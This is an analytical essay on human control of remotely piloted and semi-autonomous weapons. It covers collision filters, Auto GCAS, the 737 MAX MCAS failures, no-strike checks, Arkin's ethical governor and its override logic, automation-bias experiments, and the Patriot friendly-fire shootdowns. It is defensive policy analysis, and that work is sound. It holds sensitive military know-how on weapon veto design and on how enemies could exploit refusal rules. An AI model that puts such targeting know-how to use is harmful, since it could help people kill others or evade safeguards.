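Terminal guidance would carry over easily to a drone that the pilot steers by leaning, because the pilot's movements stop mattering once the target is marked and the link is lost. It is less suited to a humanoid robot that copies its pilot, because the pilot aims with the arms and there may be no marked target for the software to follow. A designer could add a way to mark targets, but the robot would then stop copying its pilot when it matters most who is aiming.

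The practical case is also weaker for a humanoid than for a drone. A drone in a steep dive has only seconds to hit its target or get clear, while a humanoid that loses contact can often stand still and wait. The army may lose the robot by waiting, but that is a much smaller loss than killing the wrong person.

A robot that held its last pose, as OmniClone does, would fall if it froze with one foot in the air, so its balance software has to finish the step first. If the robot's finger had just copied the pilot pulling the trigger, holding that pose would be worse, because an automatic rifle would keep firing. The separate trigger proposed earlier would solve this if it needed a continuous signal from the pilot, like the handle a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

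Some movements are safer to finish than to interrupt. If the link fails while the robot is throwing a live grenade, freezing would leave the grenade in its hand, perhaps next to friendly soldiers. The software should probably complete the throw, even though the pilot can no longer stop it. A throw takes less than a second, so the pilot could hardly have stopped it with a working link either. Raising a rifle and firing is different, because the robot can safely stop at any point before the shot.

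Another danger arises when the link returns. Suppose the robot has been standing with its rifle pointing left, and the pilot has turned right to speak to someone. If the robot immediately copied the pilot's new pose, the muzzle would sweep across everyone in between. The software would need to keep the trigger disabled until the pilot had moved back into the robot's pose and deliberately taken control again.

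## The case for letting the machine refuse a command

A robot that ignores its trigger until the pilot is back in position is refusing a command, and few people would object. Supporters of the fourth position also want certain commands to have no effect even when the link works and the pilot means them, because pilots make mistakes and panic, and some have deliberately attacked civilians.

How well a machine can do this depends on what its designers want it to block.

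| Type of veto | What it blocks | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Collisions, falls and excessive force | Distances, speeds and forces |
| Place | Entering or attacking a listed area | Where the machine and its target are, and an accurate map |
| Legality | Firing on a protected person | Who the person is and what they are doing |

A laser can measure the distance to a wall, but no sensor measures whether a man is surrendering.

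### Cutting a command to a safe size

Engineers often build a physical veto as a safety filter, which is software between the incoming command and the motors. If h is the pilot's command, the filter looks for the command u that makes

‖u − h‖²

as small as possible while keeping the machine within its limits. If h is already safe, u equals h and the pilot notices nothing. Blending, by contrast, changes the pilot's command whenever the software would have done something different.

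Suppose a drone is four metres from a wall and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from a speed v takes v²/2a metres, where a is the braking rate, so at a distance d the drone can safely approach at no more than

√(2ad) = √(2 × 4 × 4) = 5.7 metres per second

If the pilot commands 8 metres per second towards the wall and 2 along it, the filter cuts the 8 to 5.7 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The limit falls as the drone gets closer, to 2.8 metres per second at one metre and zero at the wall.

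Any delay of T seconds before braking starts uses up some of the distance, so the limit has to satisfy

vT + v²/2a = d

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the safe speed limit drops to 5.3 metres per second. That is optimistic for a four-rotor drone, which needs two to four times as long just to tilt by ten degrees. Braking by hand would add about 0.3 seconds for the video, the remote pilot's response and the radio, lowering the limit to 4.3 metres per second. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to want the filter, because it lets them safely fly faster near obstacles.

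The filter can fail if its measurements are wrong. If the sensor reads four metres when the wall is three metres away, the drone will hit the wall at about 2.8 metres per second. If the sensor registers smoke as a wall, the drone will stop in the open, where somebody may shoot it down.

Collision filters can also interfere with weapons. An FPV drone has to crash into its target, so someone must switch off the filter before the attack. On a humanoid with a rifle, even the smallest safe change to an arm movement can spoil the aim. If the filter moves the muzzle to keep the arm off a door frame, the shot could hit somebody the pilot never aimed at. The robot should therefore disable the trigger whenever the filter is changing the arms' movement.

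### An override that stays within limits

A pilot can override the software's plan while its safety limits stay in force. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that drills concrete, places brackets and drives screws. The pilot wears a virtual-reality headset and holds a controller in each hand, and the arms copy the hands' movements on an adjustable scale. Under shared control, the robot blends the pilot's commands with the software's, but when the pilot squeezes a grip button to override it, the pilot's command replaces the blend completely.

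If S stands for the safety filter, the robot carries out one of three commands:

| Situation | Command |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop or safety interlock is active | 0 |
| Pilot is overriding | S(pilot's command) |
| Otherwise | S(blended command) |

The filter enforces limits on the workspace, speed and force. Depending on the problem, it trims the command, rejects it, stops the robot or pulls the tool back. The pilot can move the arm somewhere the software had not planned, but no faster than 15 centimetres a second, or 8 during contact. While the robot is drilling or tightening a screw, the emergency stop is the only override, presumably because a sideways tug could jam the tool. The stop takes about 120 milliseconds, during which an arm at top speed moves 18 millimetres.

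Ten beginners each made ten attempts at every task by hand and ten under shared control. They drilled a hole successfully in 53 per cent of attempts by hand and 82 per cent under shared control. They successfully placed brackets, which involved turning the arm around to reach behind the concrete, in 4 per cent of attempts by hand and 81 per cent under shared control. The robot had no unintended collisions. In two of the shared drilling attempts, it reached its force limit and withdrew the drill, leaving the pilot to recover.

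The limits did not stop people from doing useful work. However, Chen and colleagues did not run the robot without the filter, so the trials don't show how many accidents it prevented. A combat robot restricted to 15 centimetres a second would be nearly useless, so an army would have to loosen the limits a great deal, and they would then protect less.

### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter aircraft provide a much longer record of software overruling a pilot. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or been concentrating on a target. Since late 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

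The Auto GCAS software predicts whether an aircraft is about to crash from its position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* adds that the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes temporary control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

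The system stays out of the pilot's way by acting late. Design rules published by Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighters, require it to leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. Before the system entered service, a test team put an F-16 through about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

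Lockheed Martin credits the anti-crash system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in separate incidents that year, and Popular Science reports that both would almost certainly have died without the system.

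The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 collisions with the ground. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The claim comes from one of the system's developers, and the tallies of saves do not count needless activations. Even so, the system has saved a dozen aircraft, which is strong evidence that a machine veto can work in military service.

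The pilot can still cancel an automatic recovery, which in the F-16 means holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. An unconscious pilot, who needs the recovery most, cannot cancel it. The system rarely conflicts with what the pilot wants, because hardly any pilot intends to fly into the ground.

A remote pilot doesn't pass out in a hard turn, and a crash usually destroys only the machine. The method would still be useful for a drone whose pilot has lost the picture or misjudged its height, but the moral case for it is weaker when no one is on board.

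A loss in Taiwan illustrates one limit of the ground collision avoidance system. An F-16V disappeared off the coast in January 2026 after its pilot reported a software anomaly and seemed disoriented. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that 139 of Taiwan's F-16Vs lacked the system. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the loss on its absence. He explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

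### When the software pushes the nose down

Software that acts on false information can be much worse than the loss of a safety system, which leaves the pilot no worse off than before it was installed. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the tail when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

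On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down. The pilots used a switch to bring it back up, but the software could push it down again five seconds after they released the switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. False sensor data also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

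The pilots could have stopped the software from moving the tail by using two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. A crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before had used them and landed safely. But Boeing had left the software, called MCAS, out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was happening while struggling to control the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again.

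Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. All three changes would suit a remotely piloted machine. A remote pilot may need them more, because someone in a control room cannot feel the nose drop and sees it only after a delay. An enemy may also create false readings on purpose, which Boeing's engineers did not have to consider.

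### Places the machine will not attack

Armed forces keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without it and mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized. A gun that checked its aim against the list could have prevented the attack if someone had loaded the list.

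The software checks that the distance from the aim point to the protected site is greater than the weapon's damage radius plus the possible error in position. Suppose a truck is 100 metres from a hospital, the damage radius is 40 metres and the position could be wrong by 10 metres. The software allows the attack because 100 is more than 50. If jamming increases the possible error to 80 metres, the sum is 120 and the software blocks the attack.

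An enemy could therefore use a jammer to protect a truck parked near a hospital. If the designers told the software to ignore the uncertainty, both the truck and the hospital would lose that protection. Blocking the attack seems the better choice, since the army can wait for the truck to drive away.

Whoever draws the boundaries has considerable power over the war. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused. Starlink was only the radio link, but a foreign businessman had in effect vetoed an attack by choosing where the link would work. An army that buys armed robots with built-in boundaries would want to know who can change those boundaries.

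### A governor for weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to extend the veto to attacks that would break the laws of war. With funding from the US Army, he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", named after the device James Watt used to control the speed of steam engines. The ethical governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack.

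The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a cultural landmark. It then checks the statements against a list of prohibitions, F, taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and a list of obligations, O, which set out what the orders require the machine to attack. It may fire only if

not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

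*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a machine that blocks an attack if any rule prohibits it or if the orders don't call for it. The paper argues that this makes responsibility easier to assign, because the operator has to read and accept each obligation before the mission.

If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It weighs the remaining harm against the target's military importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target rated 2 justified low collateral damage, and only a target rated 5 justified high collateral damage. If no combination is acceptable, the weapon does not fire and the operator receives the reason.

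Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone whose other software tried to attack every enemy it found. In one scenario, fighters had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The team based this on a 2006 press report that American forces had declined to bomb Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point where the drone could release a 500-pound bomb and spare both buildings, and allowed the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

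These demonstrations tested the logic but not the hardest part, which is telling fighters from civilians. The team assumed that sensors would eventually be able to do this, and used made-up values for the weapons' effects and the acceptable levels of harm. In Human Rights Watch's example of the frightened mother, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still allow the robot to kill a child holding a toy gun.

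Better sensors would not solve the problem of the taxi, because whether the deaths of its passengers would be excessive depends on what destroying the convoy would achieve. If the convoy was about to attack a town, a commander might accept a risk that would be indefensible if the convoy was driving home. A rating of 2 entered before take-off cannot reflect news that arrives during the flight.

These objections are strongest against a robot that chooses its own targets, which is what Arkin designed the governor for. On a piloted machine, a human has already judged the target and the software only provides a second check. Suppose pilots order 100 shots, of which 90 are lawful and ten are at protected people. Software that recognises only six of those ten people, and wrongly blocks one lawful shot in 20, would stop six wrongful shots and four or five lawful ones. Even software this poor at assessing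 context would be worth having, provided the pilots checked their targets as carefully as they did without it.

An enemy who learned the machine's rules for refusing to fire could exploit them, for example by meeting in cemeteries, or by raising his hands whenever a drone appeared and running once it turned away. Human soldiers face the same trick, but they can notice when a man repeats it. A machine that always refuses to fire on raised hands would need a person to decide how to respond to him.

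### Who may cancel a veto

If the machine refuses a command to avoid a collision, the pilot should usually be able to override it without anyone else's approval, because there are good reasons to scrape a drone through a window or crash it on purpose. But the pilot may not know why a building is on a list of restricted places, so the people who maintain the list are better placed to make an exception when the machine refuses for that reason.

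Arkin and colleagues propose that overriding the governor's legal veto on a shot should require coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read and acknowledge each rule the shot would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop the weapon without giving a reason, using what Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as a big red button that says "don't shoot".

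They add that it may be wise to leave out the first kind of override. The machine could then wrongly hold its fire, but no operator could make it break its rules. They also argue that a robot should refuse unlawful orders, because soldiers have a duty to obey only lawful ones.

Their formula for combining the governor's decision with the override has a flaw. It uses an "exclusive or", meaning that an override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

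| Governor | Override | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No | Cannot fire |
| Block | Yes | Can fire |
| Permit | No | Can fire |
| Permit | Yes | Cannot fire |

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the shot. A second later, a civilian appears and the governor changes its decision to "block". If the override is still on, the formula reverses that decision too and enables the weapon, although the operator and the governor both want it to hold fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but separate signals would be safer. If G is the governor's permission, P is permission from two people and X is a stop command from anyone, the rule could be

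fire only if (G or P) and not X

so that a stop command could never release the weapon.

The two errors should be treated differently because a pilot can often repeat a shot that the machine wrongly blocked, but nobody can undo a wrongful killing. The designer chooses how much weight to give this difference. A designer who considers a wrongful killing nine times as bad as a missed lawful shot should have the machine block the shot whenever the chance that the person is protected is more than one in ten.

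If a gunman is about to fire on a group of soldiers and the machine refuses to shoot him, they may die while the pilot looks for a superior with the second code. Wrongly refusing could then be about as bad as wrongly firing, which would raise the threshold to one chance in two. To apply this higher threshold, the software would have to recognise that the soldiers were in danger, which is another judgement about context. A fixed threshold avoids the need for that judgement, but some soldiers may die as a result.

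A milder safeguard suits a machine under a pilot's direct control. Arkin and colleagues suggest that when a shot appears to break a rule, the machine should first show a warning, and the operator should have to pull the trigger a second time to fire. This would be easy to add to a mirrored humanoid with a separate trigger, though it might delay the pilot by a second in a firefight. It could stop someone who had mistaken a hospital for an enemy base, but a pilot who intended to kill a civilian would just pull the trigger again.

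## Whether pilots notice and correct a machine's errors

A warning before a shot helps only if the pilot responds to it sensibly. Pilots have to do more under shared control and terminal guidance, because the software is already steering and they have to catch its mistakes.

If guidance software loses the truck it was following and locks onto a family car, stopping the attack takes five steps, any of which can fail.

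| Step | In this example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pilot sees the square on the screen jump to another vehicle | The pilot is looking elsewhere, or the video has frozen |
| Understand | The pilot realises that the new vehicle is a civilian car | The picture is too poor, or the pilot assumes the software has corrected itself |
| Decide | The pilot chooses to stop the attack | The pilot trusts the software more than the picture |
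| Act | The pilot gives the command to abort | The pilot uses the wrong control or has forgotten which mode the drone is in |
| Machine responds | The drone turns away | The link is down, or the drone is too close to miss |

If each step works 90 per cent of the time once the previous one has worked, the override works only 59 per cent of the time. Flip-Team combines much of this chain into a single probability, but an army that wanted to raise that probability would need to know which step was failing.

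### When the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can make a pilot follow bad advice, or do nothing because the machine gave no alarm.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these errors with a simulated drone strike. People saw a series of eight grey images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and people could then change theirs before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot answered at random, so it disagreed with people half the time whether they were right or wrong.

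The researchers ran 12 rounds with each person, first in a laboratory with a humanoid robot and then online with three simulated robots.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

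People were usually right at first, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong. That is why the online group did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

A humanlike manner made little difference. People online changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that showed its answer in a text box. A label on a pilot's screen might therefore be nearly as persuasive as a talking robot.

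People did use some judgement. They were less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident to begin with.

The participants had no way to check the robot's answers, though. The symbol had gone, nobody told them how well they were doing, and they didn't know that the robot was guessing. Someone who is only half sure can reasonably take a second opinion. A drone pilot can often look at the target again, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. The result is still relevant to a pilot who sees only a few blurred pixels.

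People also became about 16 points out of 100 more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was worthless. This is a problem for the machine veto. In the earlier example, the software failed to recognise four of the ten protected people whom pilots ordered it to shoot, and a pilot who was used to its warnings might take its silence as confirmation.

### When people can check

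In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then gave people advice that they attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted them about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in nearly half of all disagreements. They had reason to doubt themselves, since they had identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice.

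In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their model predicts that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would change an answer after 20 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a short introductory course could leave a new pilot trusting AI more than no course would. However, the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

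Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to settle the question, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians in 9 per cent. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

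The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but cannot fully remove the other differences.

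Another of the paper's findings is doubtful. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. The analysis is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the AI agreed. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answers would then count as having rejected correct advice. This problem doesn't affect the result on wrong advice, because a person can follow wrong advice only by giving up a right answer.

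Soldiers may also treat moral advice differently from advice about what is in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. These were self-reports, and participants might act differently under pressure. A guidance system, however, puts a square around a vehicle, which looks like a statement of fact, and offers no moral advice.

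The studies differ sharply on how easily a machine can mislead people, and whether people could check the machine's answer probably explains much of the difference. Holbrook's volunteers had only their memory of a symbol, while the cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide. A pilot with a steady picture and several seconds to study it is more like the cadets, while one who marks a target 200 metres away through a cheap camera is more like Holbrook's volunteers.

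### Taking over after the software fails

In these experiments people had to make a judgement every round, but a pilot supervising a machine that usually works may have nothing to do for long periods and then have to take over immediately.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, gave people different amounts of help, from suggestions to full control, and then failed. The people who understood their situation least well took longer to make decisions after the failure. In terms of the five steps, people under full automation could still notice the facts in front of them but were worse at understanding what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working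 on the problem to passively watching the system solve it.

Endsley and David Kaber followed this up in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people did a simulated control task while software took over different parts of it. While the software worked, performance improved most when it carried out the actions, but people who had not been carrying them out themselves recovered less well when it failed.

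This favours keeping the pilot in manual control, and so gives some support to mirrored machines. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies of how much to automate as somewhat mixed. Which tasks people keep also seems to matter more than how often they do them. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people worked with automation for anywhere from none to all of the time. The proportion had little effect on their awareness or performance, though it changed their workload. Handing control back to a drone pilot for a few minutes every hour might therefore do little to keep the pilot ready.

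### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented cases of crews failing to correct a weapon's mistakes involve the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A person must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen.

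The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

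The British inquiry found several causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land matched it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power. The Patriot crew lacked the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

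The crew noticed the symbol, made a decision and acted on it within the minute, but they misunderstood the symbol. The missing reply must have looked like separate confirmation, but the Patriot's software had already used it to help classify the target, so one broken transmitter produced what looked like two pieces of evidence. A drone pilot could face the same problem if the software's label and the picture on the screen both came from one faulty camera. A second drone overhead would be a better check.

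More time might have helped even without better information. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby, so that the Patriots could track targets but not fire until someone had checked again. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard led to the second shootdown. In early April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant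 Nathan White (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005).

The failure here came at the fourth step, when the officer gave an order that the machine interpreted differently than he intended. An armed robot could have the same flaw if re-engaging its trigger also reactivated an old firing command.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence seemed clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces the problem back years. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misidentified targets, but the crews' training did not cover this. They practised routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The board itself said the system was too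 lethal for crews with such limited training.

Two of the 11 targets that American Patriots engaged in that campaign, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. This figure excludes the occasions when crews correctly held their fire, so it isn't the rate at which crews made wrong decisions. It was still high enough that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

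New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a similar mistake in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

Teaching crews to distrust the machine would cause other deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

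### Whether moving with the machine helps

The pilot of a mirrored machine is unlikely to get bored the way Patriot crews did. While it is copying, the machine moves only when the pilot does, so the pilot has to follow what is happening. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest that someone who is already making the movements will recover better if the software fails. This advantage disappears if the machine patrols by itself and the pilot puts on the suit only when it finds something.

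Controlling the robot's movements can keep a pilot from watching for errors. A pilot concentrating on where to put the robot's feet may miss a change in a target's label, especially if delay adds to the mental effort, as it seemed to for Chen's drivers.

A machine's small corrections can feel like the pilot's own movements. In 1998 the neuroscientists Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod had people draw a straight line to a target on a tablet. They could not see their hands, only a line on a screen, which a computer bent to one side by up to 10 degrees. People moved their hands the other way to compensate, and the line reached the target, but they were largely unaware of doing this. When Andrea Slachevsky and colleagues increased the distortion gradually in a 2001 experiment, healthy people did not notice it until it reached 14 degrees on average.

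The usual explanation for why pilots miss the software's small corrections is that the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares it with what the senses detect. Nobody moves with perfect accuracy, so the brain ignores small differences. A machine that copies the pilot's movements makes the corrections even harder to notice because its own copying errors hide them.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the robot's hand normally lands off target by a random amount with a standard deviation σ, and the software sometimes adds a correction δ that always points the same way. After n movements, the correction stands out from the random error by

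d = δ√n/σ

If σ is 20 millimetres, about the smallest average joint error in the OmniClone tests, and δ is 10 millimetres, then d is 0.5 after one movement. Even an ideal observer asked whether the software was correcting the hand would be right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. After 16 movements, d is 2 and the observer would be right 84 per cent of the time. A pilot in a firefight doesn't get 16 attempts and is busy with other things.

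With the rifle in the earlier example, a 10-millimetre correction at the muzzle would shift the shot by about a metre at 50 metres, enough to hit the person standing next to the target. A pilot who could see the sight clearly on the screen would probably notice it settle on the wrong person, so the danger is greatest when the video is delayed or the sight is hard to see.

Pilots may be least suspicious of a correction when it seems to help. Wen Wen and colleagues (2015) asked people to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible with two keys. When the computer ignored their wrong key presses, people performed better and felt more in control, even though a large share of their commands had no effect. The beginner on Birdly, who felt in control while software kept pushing his drone upwards, fits this pattern.

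People feel less in control as a machine gives them more help. David Coyle and colleagues found in 2012 that a computer could help people move a pointer to a target without reducing their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, but only up to a point. To measure this, they relied on the fact that people judge the time between an action and its effect to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect. The same year, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method with a flight simulator and found that people's sense of agency fell as automation took over more of the task.

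These results are compatible because people notice when the machine takes over the task but can miss, or even welcome, a small change that brings the result they wanted. Pilots would therefore find it hardest to detect small corrections, the ones designers are most likely to consider harmless.

None of these experiments involved a weapon or a remotely controlled humanoid. They show that the problem is plausible for an armed mirrored machine, but not how large a correction its pilot would miss. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving pilots a simulated rifle, shifting its aim by different amounts and asking after each shot whether the software had interfered.

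### What has helped

Training that includes failures seems to work better than telling people that a machine can fail. The robot in Holbrook's experiments told people it was fallible, and most followed it anyway. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people learned to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed false advice. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing scenarios and surprises.

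Another possibility is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced overtrust in a computer that helped people plan healthy meals. But their own volunteers had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A pilot in the last seconds of an attack would also have little time for extra thought.

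Showing pilots how confident the software is can help if the display updates as conditions change. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, where a computer advised them on handling ice on the aircraft. Some knew only how reliable the computer was overall, while others saw its confidence change as they flew. Those with the changing display stalled the aircraft significantly less often and were more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. Such a display would probably not have saved the Tornado, though, because the aircraft matched the Patriot's criteria.

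A push on the pilot's hand could reveal a correction that would otherwise feel natural. Bernard's drone experiment gave mixed evidence for this, and people can come to depend on a force that is always present. In 2015 Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues had 32 people drive a simulated car whose steering wheel pushed them towards the middle of the lane. Continuous pushing kept them closer to the middle than pushing only when they strayed by more than half a metre. But when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, the people used to continuous pushing briefly steered worse, and the others did not. For a rifle, a push that occurs only when the software changes the aim by more than a set amount would be easier to interpret than a constant pull. That threshold would have to be small, since a shift of even 10 millimetres at the muzzle can change who is hit.

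A pilot who controls fewer machines can pay more attention to each one. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found in 2007 that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did about as well with 12 as with 8, but significantly worse with 16. Performance also fell when people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Those missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional decisions, so a pilot could handle far fewer machines that need constant steering.

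A mirrored humanoid would normally need its own pilot, because one person can't act out two different fights at once. This protects the pilot's attention but requires as many pilots as active robots. An army short of pilots would have a reason to let the robots walk and patrol by themselves, with one person switching between them whenever something happened. At each switch, the pilot would be like Endsley and Kiris's volunteers, taking over a situation that a machine had been handling.

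## Whether direct human control prevents wrongful killing

The pilot of a mirrored humanoid might aim and fire personally, which would leave less software to supervise. Whether that would protect civilians depends on how people behave when they make the decision themselves. Official investigators have examined two American air strikes and a long series of Russian drone attacks in which people, not software, chose the targets. The drone crews flew with control sticks, so these cases don't show how people would aim with their bodies, but they do show how people decide whom to kill while watching video.

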